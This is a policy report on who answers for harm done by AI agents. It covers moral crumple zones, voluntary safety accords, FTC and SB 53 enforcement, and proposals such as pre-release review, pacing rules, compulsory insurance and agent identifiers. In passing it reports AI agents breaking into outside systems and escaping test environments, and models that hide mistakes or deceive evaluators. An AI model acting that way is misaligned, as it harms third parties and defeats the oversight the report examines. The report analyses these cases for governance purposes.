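Blame can also fall on one person who had little control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a **moral crumple zone**. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and a human operator can similarly absorb the blame for a failure and protect the technology and its makers. One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the plane's speed sensors, and the autopilot switched off. The pilots suddenly had to fly manually in confusing conditions, and automation had left them with little practice. They made serious mistakes, but blaming the crash on "pilot error" leaves out how the system had put them in that position.

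The same could easily happen with AI agents. In a hypothetical hospital, a clerk has to approve everything an agent does. The agent sends 600 requests in an eight-hour shift, which leaves less than a minute for each. One contains an instruction to delete patients' records, and the clerk approves it. Because the approval is logged as a human decision, the hospital and its software supplier both blame the clerk. But the clerk had no realistic chance of checking every request, and the people who designed the job could have known that.

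Sparrow recognised the same danger for officers. Armies could declare commanding officers responsible for whatever an autonomous weapon did, but might then punish those officers for acts they could not control. People can also blame themselves for harm they could not prevent. A reviewer on Jotwell, a site about legal scholarship, recalls an argument that fully autonomous cars should not have steering wheels, because after a deadly crash the person in the car might feel guilty for not intervening, even though no human could have reacted in time.

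Requiring a human to approve an agent's decisions therefore makes the right person responsible only if that person has enough time and information to judge the request, and the power to refuse it.

### Compensation does not settle blame

Matthias treats moral and legal responsibility mostly together, which makes the gap seem like a bigger problem for the law than it is. The law already makes some people pay for harm that was not their fault, and a legislature could extend this liability to the careful lab. Matthias notes that societies use taxes and insurance to spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault. The patient's family could therefore receive full compensation even if the philosophical argument is sound.

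Payment would leave other things unresolved, however. If each lab's insurer paid $5 million, the family harmed by the lab that ignored repeated warnings would receive the same amount as the family harmed by the lab that did everything right. The first family would have good reason to feel that the money was not enough. Both families might also want to know what happened and hear someone acknowledge that it mattered.

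Kiener argues that even a careful lab must answer to the people it harms. The argument builds on the philosopher Bernard Williams's case of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver does not deserve blame, but it would be appalling if he told the parents that their child's death was just bad luck and had nothing to do with him. Kiener thinks he must answer to them because he caused a kind of harm that drivers have a duty to guard against. He may only need to explain what happened, say that he took care, and perhaps apologise.

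Kiener calls this **strict moral answerability**. It is strict because it does not require fault, but unlike strict liability, it does not expose anyone to punishment or payment. Many people may be answerable for one accident. In one of Kiener's examples, a self-driving car's software speeds up after mistaking a gap in the fog for clear weather, and the car skids because its owner has fitted tyres with less grip. Neither the software's mistake nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash. Kiener assumes that neither the engineer nor the owner was at fault, but thinks both should answer for their part. Kiener therefore thinks AI creates an abundance of responsibility instead of a gap.

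Other philosophers would not call this responsibility. David Shoemaker, for example, thinks people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement, and the driver's judgement was fine. One could say the driver owes the parents kindness and honesty without being responsible for the death. The disagreement is partly about words, since both sides can agree on how the driver should behave. Kiener's view doesn't refute Matthias and Sparrow on blame, because it accepts that the driver is blameless.

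### Taking responsibility voluntarily

Kiener has also argued that people can make themselves answerable for harm when they otherwise would not be, and develops this idea alongside strict answerability in a book (Kiener 2025). Taking responsibility in this way works rather like making a promise. If you promise to help a friend move house, you create an obligation that your friend can insist on or release you from. In the same way, the head of the careful lab could say to the patient's family, "I take responsibility for this," and would then owe them any explanations they demanded.

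Kiener limits this power in two ways. First, only people who were involved in developing or using the system can take responsibility, since it would be meaningless, or even insulting, for a stranger to do so. Second, people can take on a duty to answer for harm, but they cannot make themselves blameworthy. The philosophers Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed that a senior commander could accept blame in advance for whatever a military robot did. Kiener objects that blame requires fault, so accepting it in advance is unnecessary if the commander did something wrong and cannot make blame fair if the commander did not.

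An obvious weakness is that people may not volunteer. Kiener replies that taking responsibility can be a duty if the harm is severe and nobody else can do so meaningfully, and that an employer could make it a condition of certain jobs. Goetze (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, goes further, arguing that computing professionals are ethically required to take responsibility for the systems they design, even when they are not to blame for the harm. At a frontier developer, it would make most sense to expect this from senior executives, because they decide which risks the company takes. A junior engineer who had to answer for everything could become another crumple zone.

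Companies also have reasons to say they take responsibility while doing little about it. A better test is whether they answer questions from victims and the public. OpenAI's record on this after the Hugging Face attack is mixed, since it let outside researchers study its agents' behaviour but not the quality of its own response.

The law can discourage companies from admitting fault. In California civil cases, plaintiffs can use an admission of fault to prove liability, but not an expression of sympathy to an accident victim or their family. A company's lawyers may therefore advise it to express sympathy without saying what it did wrong. After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI's chief executive apologised for not alerting the police, yet its lawyers later denied any duty to warn. These positions are compatible, since people can owe an apology for failing to do something the law did not require.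 But the victims' families might reasonably wonder how much responsibility the company had taken.

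## Do voluntary commitments fill the gaps?

Voluntary commitments fill some gaps, but only for the companies that make them and only while those companies keep them. The main recent American example is an accord that six AI companies signed at the White House on September 29, 2026. It covers some conduct that SB 53 doesn't, such as break-ins by AI agents that injure no one, but nobody can sue a company merely for breaking the accord. A voluntary promise gains legal force mainly when the company misleads people about whether it is keeping the promise, or puts the promise in the framework that SB 53 requires it to follow.

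### What the six companies promised

President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. The idea for the accord was about a week old. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that it came from a conversation Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had at a state dinner. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch where the others agreed to the accord, but neither company signed.

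The one-page accord describes four layers of control. First, each company should monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, and ensure that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes it. Second, an internal team should check that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems. Third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator should make its own assessment. Fourth, an independent committee of the board should receive reports from all of them.

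The clause on hacking narrows a gap in coverage. It has no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage, so it would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which California decided its law did not cover. However, the four layers do not mention protecting model weights from theft or require a company to tell the victim or a regulator about an incident. The auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", which presumably means as the company intended. The audits in Illinois's new law have the same weakness.

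The accord set no penalties and, at first, no dates. On December 3 the companies agreed on dates with the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Stan (2026) lists the dates in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Date | Commitment | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | The team's size and powers |
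| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor | When the audit must finish |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap for technical safety controls | What the controls must achieve |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | How strict the standards must be |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance | Whether the meeting happens on time |

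The word "aim" comes from the White House's statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The minimum standards are also "internal", so each company can write its own. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

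### Who can hold a company to its word?

Trump called the accord "morally binding". The meaning of that phrase depends partly on who received the promise. If the companies made it to Trump, he could release them whenever he liked. But the text refers to building a positive future for "the American people and the world", according to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). That makes the public a more plausible recipient, and a president who lost interest in the accord could not waive the promise on everyone's behalf. The signatories arguably owe something to one another too, since each accepts burdens because it expects its rivals to do the same.

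It is also unclear how a company can be morally bound. Companies do not feel guilt, and the executives who signed may leave. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, signed for that company, and a successor might be less embarrassed to break the promise. Still, we expect a company to repay its debts after its managers change, and it seems reasonable to expect whoever is in charge to keep its public promises too.

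Anyone may complain about a breach, but few people would be able to notice one, because none of the four layers requires a company to publish the auditor's findings. A court would probably not treat the accord as a contract, because the companies do not seem to have received anything in exchange for their promises, and "morally binding" suggests that nobody meant to create legal duties. Customers could make the same promises enforceable by putting them in their own contracts. A large hospital group, for example, could require a developer to have its controls audited every year and to share the results, and could sue if it did not.

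The government could press developers to keep their promises without going to court. Trump said that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord does not let the task force punish anyone, but officials have other powers. In June the administration applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public access, according to the Center for American Progress, a think tank. A developer might therefore keep its promises for fear that officials would use such powers against it. This incentive is real but unpredictable, and officials could use the same powers for reasons unrelated to safety.

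Outsiders can do even less about commitments they cannot read. The Center for American Progress also reports that in August the administration finished a separate voluntary framework for frontier developers but declined to publish it. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the president to release it.

### When a safety claim becomes deception

The FTC can treat a false safety claim as a deceptive business practice. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices, whether or not the company meant to deceive them. In 2020, for example, the FTC alleged that the video-call company Zoom had advertised end-to-end encryption, which no law required it to offer, while keeping keys that could give it access to customers' meetings.

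An AI developer could make a false safety claim without knowing it. In the tests that led to Anthropic's accidental break-ins, the instructions said that Claude had no internet access, according to Brinsa (2026), in *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence*. The earliest break-ins happened in April, but Anthropic didn't find them until late July. If Anthropic had told its customers during those months that its tests were sealed off from the internet, the claim would have been false, although nobody had lied. The FTC could still have treated it as deceptive if it was likely to affect what customers bought. SB 53 also bans misleading statements, but it allows a good-faith defence.

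Zweifel-Keegan argues in *A view from DC* that the FTC can enforce commitments like those in the accord, but this is only partly true. If a developer announces that an independent auditor has checked its controls, when the auditor has only read a slide presentation, the FTC would have a good case. If the developer instead admits that it has not hired an auditor, the case is much weaker, because the FTC would probably have to show that the original promise had misled people. The accord could help show this, since it states that the four layers will give customers and the public confidence in the technology. A general assurance that a company "takes safety seriously" is usually too vague to count as deception.

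The FTC also generally cannot fine a developer for a first deceptive statement. It usually obtains an order, which often lasts 20 years, and can then seek penalties of more than $50,000 for each violation of that order. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle charges that it had broken an earlier privacy order.

Auditors can also be liable for deception. TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices, promised to recheck its clients every year. The FTC alleged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of these checks, and in 2014 the company agreed to pay $200,000. If an AI auditor advertised annual tests of a developer's controls and did not carry them out, the FTC could bring a similar case.

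According to Zweifel-Keegan, the FTC's investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and METR reportedly focuses on controls over agents, handling of consumer data and incidents in which agents left their test environments. CBS News reported in October that the agency had confirmed subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer-protection violations. Axios reported later that month that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The FTC is using its power over unfair and deceptive practices, so a case might not depend on promises. A practice can be unfair if it causes consumers substantial harm that they cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh.

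FTC chair Andrew Ferguson is also a vice chair of the task force that oversees the accord, so he will know what the companies promised. But he might have to decide whether to sue over commitments that his own administration has presented as a success.

Other people can sometimes sue over false safety claims. The California Supreme Court held in 2002 that Nike's public statements about conditions in its suppliers' factories could count as advertising, even though Nike had made many of them in press releases and letters. Since 2004, private plaintiffs under the state's Unfair Competition Law have had to show they lost money or property. Public prosecutors can sue without such a loss, as California's attorney general has done against OpenAI. Investors may also have claims if a company sells shares using a prospectus that is materially false about safety.

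All these claims protect people who relied on a statement. Hugging Face lost its data, but not because it relied on a promise from OpenAI, so deception law would do little for a victim in its position.

### Promises that SB 53 makes binding

Under SB 53, a large developer can face a penalty for failing to follow its published framework, even if nobody relied on it. For example, a developer whose framework says that outside auditors test its controls every year would violate the law by skipping a year. The Attorney General cannot use SB 53 to enforce the same promise if the company made it only at the White House.

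Companies can therefore choose which promises become binding. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and described its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. This lets a company publish ambitious goals without risking a penalty for each one it misses, and it isn't dishonest. But a customer who reads both documents may not realise that only the Frontier Compliance Framework creates a duty under SB 53.

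The penalties also give lawyers a reason to keep the binding document vague. Customers may press for precision, because a hospital comparing two developers can learn something from a precise promise. New York's stricter demand for detail may also help, but a developer could meet it by describing a weak practice in detail.

The size of the penalty matters too. If delaying a model by a month would cost a developer $200 million, a $1 million penalty would not persuade it to wait. The embarrassment of a public lawsuit might be a stronger deterrent.

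### Anthropic's promise to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its protections fell short. The company argued that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose much of its ability to do safety research. It also found that tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. The new policy replaced the commitment with public safety goals, regular risk reports and recommendations for the whole industry.

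Chris Painter of METR, who had reviewed a draft of the new policy, told Time he worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could increase gradually with no single moment that forced the company to stop. Critics can also reply that competition was foreseeable. A company is most tempted to continue when its rivals do, so that is when outsiders most need its promise to pause. If the promise lapses in that situation, they cannot rely on it.

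Anthropic may well be right that a lone pause would achieve little, especially if several rivals are only weeks behind. It changed its policy openly, which is better than quietly ignoring it. Still, its argument is a strong reason to doubt voluntary commitments in general. If a burdensome precaution makes sense only when every competitor takes it, then someone has to be able to make them all take it. The White House accord partly addresses this problem, because six competitors made the same promises at once. But it does not commit any of them to pause, and companies that did not sign can carry on as before.

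### What happened to the 2023 commitments

The accord followed eight voluntary commitments that seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, made to President Biden's White House in July 2023. More companies joined later, bringing the total to 16. Among other things, the companies promised to have their models tested internally and externally before release, share information about risks and label AI-generated content. They also promised to invest in protecting unreleased model weights, which the 2026 accord's four layers leave out. The newer accord adds board oversight and an auditor who checks the company's controls.

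*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, but the average was only a little over half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A company that scored zero may have had good security and disclosed nothing about it, but the public could not verify whether it did.

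### Do voluntary rules lead to law or delay it?

Voluntary rules can arrive sooner than laws. The accord went from idea to signed document in about a week, and its outside auditors are due a year before Illinois's mandatory audits begin. Companies can also revise their commitments as they learn which precautions work. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute considers the accord's path towards self-regulation a positive step in many ways, though he thinks it leaves questions about frontier AI unanswered.

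Commitments can also become a basis for legislation. SB 53 built on the frameworks that developers were already publishing, so legislators could require something that companies had shown to be practical. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* lists earlier White House commitments among the building blocks of federal safety rules. According to the accord, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. Even before any such law, a company that keeps its promises under the accord might look better to prosecutors if they investigate it. On December 3 the Justice Department issued guidance on judging AI companies' compliance programmes, and officials highlighted controls on agents and independent testing, according to EconoTimes' *Justice Department Sets Corporate Compliance Guidance for Super Intelligence* (2026).

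Opponents worry that politicians will treat the promises as a reason not to legislate. ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026) reports that Lina Khan called self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure" and urged Congress to act. The accord's supporters already disagree about its purpose. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. On the day of the signing, Trump promised not to support calls for guardrails.

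The record since 2023 partly supports each side. Three months after the first commitments, President Biden ordered developers to report their largest training runs and safety test results to the government. Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and Congress has still not passed a general statute on frontier models. It is hard to blame the commitments for Congress's inaction, because it might have done nothing anyway. California, New York and Illinois all legislated despite them. Voluntary commitments seem to give legislators who already want to act a tested model to copy, and reluctant ones an excuse to wait. The new accord will be less useful to the first group if the companies keep the audit results confidential, because legislators will then learn little about which controls work.

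## Which governance structures have been proposed, and which gap would each close?

None of the main proposals would close all four gaps. Several would let outsiders check frontier models, and some would also let the government stop one. Others, such as compulsory insurance and records of what agents do, would make it easier to find someone who answers for harm and can pay for it. Some researchers would put more effort into helping society withstand harm the rules fail to prevent.

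*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that safety frameworks, public disclosure and risk assessments recur in American state legislation and abroad. Under most of these rules, the company judges its own work, but most of the new proposals would give part of that job to someone else.

| Proposal | Who would decide | Gap it would mainly close | Main cost |
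|---|---|---|---|
| Review before release | A government board | Duty and verification | Later releases |
| Amodei's plan | Government and licensed testers | Coverage of internal use, duty, verification | Slower research and a powerful regulator |
| "Trust but verify" | Companies, with state checks | Verification | Expert public staff |
| Compulsory insurance | Legislators set the cover, insurers the terms | Part of the duty gap; attribution only with strict liability | Premiums |
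| Registering agents | Legislators and the firms that run agents | Part of the attribution gap | Privacy |
| Records of agents' actions | Legislators and investigators | Verification, and proof for attribution | Storage and privacy |
| Named senior officer | The company, ideally with a regulator's approval | Duties that nobody inside the company owns | Cautious executives |
| Classes by risk and ownership | Legislators or courts | Attribution | Disputes over classes |
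| Resilience | Hospitals, utilities, public agencies | None, but less harm | Public money |

### Review before release

The Secure AI Development Act, a July 2026 bill from Senator Mark Warner, would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to a frontier model at least 21 days before putting it on the market. This would make access mandatory, whereas under Executive Order 14409 companies may volunteer models for cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before release. A developer that ignored the bill's requirements would face fines of at least $100,000 for each day the model remained available, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*. However, according to the law firm King & Spalding, the bill would not require the government to approve a release or make the developer fix anything.

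Warner tried a stronger version on September 29, the day of the White House accord. He asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent, a procedure that fails if any senator objects (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected.

That bill would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, which could set enforceable technical standards and security controls, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Developers would have to write safety plans and let the board see new models at least 45 days before release. They would also have to report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security.

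Enforceable standards would close much of the duty gap, because a developer could no longer comply merely by keeping its own weak promises. Early access would narrow the verification gap, but the 45 days count back from a release. OpenAI did not plan to release the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, so the board might never have seen it.

The July bill also defines frontier models differently from the state laws. The text from Senator Warner's office (2026) covers any model that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to national security or public health, or that someone could modify to do so. This definition could reach a cheaply trained open-weight model that falls below every computation threshold. But a developer would have to test its model before knowing whether the law applies.

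The main drawback of review is delay. Forty-five days is a long time for companies that are often only a few months apart, although a developer could run its own tests during the same weeks. Cruz objected mostly that the bill would give the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and he wanted a role for "independent judges". He also wanted any federal standard to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws. Brian Schatz, a co-sponsor, asked whether companies heading for the biggest share offerings in history would really put safety ahead of shareholders. His question is a good argument against self-regulation, but Cruz was not defending self-regulation, since he is working on his own bill about catastrophic risks. Letting developers appeal to a court would address much of Cruz's concern and leave the standards in place.

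A board also needs to know what to test. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises OpenAI's proposed federal framework for specifying the override of state laws far more fully than the measurement methods, danger thresholds and assessors on which the rest of the framework depends. Warner's board would face the same problem from the start.

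### What medicines and aircraft show about review

Medicines provide the best-known case for reviewing a product before sale. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), refused to approve the sedative thalidomide because she thought the evidence of its safety was too weak. In the countries that allowed it, the drug caused severe birth defects in roughly 10,000 babies. The United States had very few cases, mostly from samples that doctors handed out during trials.

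Review can also keep out good products. The economist Sam Peltzman (1973) estimated that the stricter drug rules Congress passed in 1962 more than halved the number of new drugs, with little sign that the remaining ones were better. Other researchers doubt that the rules caused the whole decline. Reviewers also have a reason to be too cautious, because people notice the victims of a bad approval much more easily than the patients who died waiting for a good drug.

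Frontier models differ from medicines in two ways that matter for approval. A drug has a stated use, and doctors can count how many patients recover, whereas a model has millions of uses. A drug is also a fixed substance, whereas a developer may alter a model the week after the review or connect it to new tools. Reviewers could still test for a few dangerous abilities, such as building a complete cyberattack, but they could not certify a model as "safe" in the way the FDA approves a drug for a disease.

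A reviewer that depends on the company it reviews can miss serious dangers. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and its own officials did not fully understand a new piece of flight-control software. Two crashes linked to that software killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Aviation regulators had decades of experience and a settled science of why aircraft fail. An AI board would have neither, so it would be even more tempted to rely on developers' staff.

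Members of Congress have proposed many other versions. A bipartisan Senate draft would combine a duty of care, a power to block unsafe models and an override of state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Senator Josh Hawley's bill would make the Energy Department test the largest systems. Senator Bernie Sanders would go furthest, permanently banning superintelligence and creating a Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). None of these appears close to becoming law. The Senate negotiations had stalled by late September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of those House bills had reached a floor vote.

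### Amodei's plan to slow the frontier

Dario Amodei of Anthropic would have the government step in well before release. In June 2026 he called for mandatory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). On November 30 he went further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes legislation with five elements, which Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, a newsletter on the AI industry, summarises. The rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

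- A company would have to assess the risks each time it started to train a frontier model or to use one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
- The government or licensed testers would test the models, with power to block both releases and training inside the company.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the company with access like an employee's, much as bank supervisors do.
- A company would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days.
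- Above certain thresholds of capability, a company could not train or deploy a model unless its safety and security had improved to match.

The waiting period targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human involvement. A developer that finished training a much stronger model on March 1 could not use it for capability research until April 30 under a 60-day wait, or May 30 under a 90-day wait. Evaluators would have that time to find problems, such as the model hiding its mistakes, before it influenced its successor.

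Much depends on how the law defines "significantly more capable". The developer in the earlier example, which retrained its model slightly every night, could argue that each version was barely better than the one before. The law could prevent this by comparing each version with the last model that had completed the waiting period. California's SB 27 would avoid having to measure capability by restarting the waiting period after any change to the weights, but that would also penalise trivial changes.

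Of the proposals for outside checking, Amodei's would close the most gaps. It would cover training and internal use, which release-based rules miss, and its thresholds could give developers a definite duty. Evaluators with employee-like access would narrow the verification gap. The researchers who studied the Hugging Face attack had to agree not to examine OpenAI's safeguards, but an evaluator with a legal right of access would not need to accept such a limit. The plan would not close the attribution gap, and Amodei does not claim it would. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which he wants existing liability law to continue alongside regulation and rejects any rule that compliance should protect a company from lawsuits.

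The record of bank supervision gives mixed support for placing evaluators inside companies. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks had. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors had seen many of the problems but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. Bank supervisors can cite standard capital and cash ratios, whereas an evaluator who thinks a model is becoming deceptive has much less evidence to cite and would need clear authority to act on a suspicion.

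Anthropic has started to follow parts of the plan. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research on making future models more capable, though safety and security work can continue. This wait could get longer over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The company also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the weights and improve alignment. No security incident prompted the delay, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026). These steps slow its development of new models, but Anthropic calls them experiments, and 14 days is less than a quarter of the shortest wait that Amodei would impose by law.

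### Is it regulatory capture?

Axios reported in December 2026 that Trump's adviser David Sacks had called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry bends regulation to serve itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the September essay that began this campaign, Amodei (2026) acknowledged that people had accused Anthropic of this before.

The charge has some merit. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was leading the AI race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing the race down. Licensed testers and resident evaluators cost money, and a challenger would have to start paying for them just as it caught up. Amodei also wants tighter export controls on China, which would hold back some of Anthropic's strongest competitors.

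Other parts of the plan don't fit the charge well. The waiting period restricts whoever has the most capable model, so competitors that were behind could keep working while the leader waited. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also opposes overriding state laws unless Congress passes something at least as strong, and Anthropic wants civil penalties that rise with global revenue and repeated violations, according to Quartz (2026). A company seeking protection would be unlikely to ask for full liability, stricter state laws and larger fines. The charge seems to be a good reason to keep Anthropic from setting the thresholds, but only a weak reason to have no thresholds at all.

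Karpf objects more broadly to the industry deciding its own pace at all. This objection applies strongly to a request from New York legislators, published by the New York State Assembly (2026), that the laboratories negotiate a joint "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that third parties could verify. The legislators do not regard the framework as a replacement for law, but it would let competitors decide how fast to compete, and such agreements can break antitrust law. Karpf's objection applies more to Anthropic's voluntary steps than to Amodei's legislation, which would give the government the final decision.

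Critics also object that the proposals do too little. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supports keeping liability and leaving states free to act, but considers even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence. If he is right, a 60-day wait would only postpone the problem.

### "Trust but verify"

The Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report is based on a different concern, that nobody yet knows enough to write good detailed rules. Under its "trust but verify" design, companies choose how to manage risks and disclose their evidence, and public bodies check their claims. The idea comes from an earlier expert report on frontier AI policy for California. Ziosi and colleagues focus on choices California still has to make, such as which companies to cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports.

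The design addresses the verification gap, but California's version relies much more on trusting developers' reports than on checking them. Suppose a developer reports that its model failed 95 of 100 attempts to break into a test network. At present an official can read that claim, but to verify it the state would need either the records of all 100 attempts or the model itself, plus someone who could tell whether the developer had tried hard enough to make the model succeed.

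The need for that expertise is the main drawback. Companies also object to handing over their secrets. Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology industry group, said the "aggressive auditing regime" in one federal bill could put trade secrets at risk, according to ArcaMax. Illinois's rule that auditors may have to read trade-secret documents on the company's premises is a workable solution.

A harder objection is that verification only checks whether a company kept the promises it chose to make, so the duty gap stays open. Supporters can reply that legislators will be able to use the evidence to decide which promises should become requirements, but that works only if the evidence arrives before a disaster. The Carnegie report warns that recursive self-improvement would raise problems SB 53 was not designed for, so the report's position is closer to Amodei's than it first appears.

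Three contributors have since moved to organisations with a stake in the outcome. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the writers, now works at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who sat on the advisory group, works at OpenAI. Another writer, Michael Chen, has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. According to the report, all three finished their work on it before they moved. Their moves are no reason to dismiss their arguments, but companies can fairly easily accept a design that begins by trusting them.

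Nuclear power offers some encouragement. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants, and unplanned shutdowns fell sharply over the next decade. But these operators mostly did not compete with each other, they all expected to suffer if one had another accident, and a government regulator could close their plants. AI developers compete for the same customers, and only the EU's regulators have anything like that power over their models.

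### Making companies insure against disasters

Legislators could require developers to carry insurance, as most places do for drivers. The usual aim is to ensure that victims get paid. A less obvious reason to require insurance is that a company may take too much risk when it could never pay for the worst outcome.

Suppose a developer has assets of $2 billion, and each year there is a 0.5% chance that one of its models will cause a $40 billion disaster for which it would be liable. Safeguards costing $50 million a year would cut that chance to 0.1%. They would prevent an average of $160 million of harm a year (0.4% of $40 billion), so society should want them. But the developer can lose at most $2 billion, so the safeguards would save it an average of only $8 million a year (0.4% of $2 billion). It does better financially by skipping them.

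If the law required the developer to insure the full $40 billion, a fair premium, ignoring the insurer's overheads, would be $200 million a year without the safeguards and $40 million with them. The safeguards would therefore save $160 million a year in premiums, well above their $50 million cost. With only $5 billion of cover, they would again cost more than they save. The premium would fall by $20 million and the developer's expected loss of its own assets by $8 million, for a total of $28 million. In this example, the safeguards pay for themselves only if the cover is at least $10.5 billion.

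Insurance gives developers a reason to adopt safeguards only if the insurer can check whether those safeguards exist. Otherwise it has to charge every developer the same premium, and a fully insured developer has even less reason to be careful. Insurers would therefore need the same access as auditors. With that access, they could act as a kind of regulator, for example by refusing cover to a developer that tested hacking agents without a proper sandbox. This could narrow the duty gap without requiring a legislature to define each precaution. Insurance alone would not close the attribution gap, because the insurer pays only if the developer is liable, which is why Weil pairs insurance with strict liability.

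Insurers might be reluctant to sell such a policy, because they set prices from past losses and no AI catastrophe has happened. They also dislike risks that could affect thousands of customers at once, as a flaw in one widely used model might. Nuclear power offers one way around these problems. American law requires each large reactor site to have about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator has to contribute up to roughly $160 million per reactor, which brings the total to about $16 billion. The industry's mutual insurer also charges plants more if they do badly in inspections, even if they haven't had an accident.

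The pool depends on contributions from more than 90 reactors. If the six companies that signed the White House accord each contributed $160 million, they would raise less than $1 billion. Even nuclear insurance can fall far short of the harm. Japanese law required cover of 120 billion yen for the Fukushima plant, but compensation after the 2011 disaster has passed 10 trillion yen, more than 80 times as much, and the government had to keep the operator solvent. An AI scheme would probably need public money behind it too, which would subsidise developers' risks unless the government charged them for the protection.

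Compulsory insurance would have the most effect on small companies with powerful models, which SB 53's revenue test leaves out. It would matter least for the largest companies, some of which could pay for a $40 billion disaster themselves.

### Knowing whose agent it was

When an AI agent does harm, the victim may not know who is behind it. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) considers giving agents identifiers, so that a website or another agent could tell what it was dealing with and who was responsible for it. A legislature could require the firm that runs an agent to register it and attach the identifier whenever the agent contacts someone else's computer. The identifier could work like a car's number plate, which anyone can write down but only the authorities can match to a person.

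In the sold-out fitness class case, the studio could have reported the identifier, and the agent's provider could have found the customer within minutes. Identifiers would close the part of the attribution gap that comes from anonymity. They would not help a tenant who knows that the landlord's agent switched off her boiler but cannot prove that anyone was careless.
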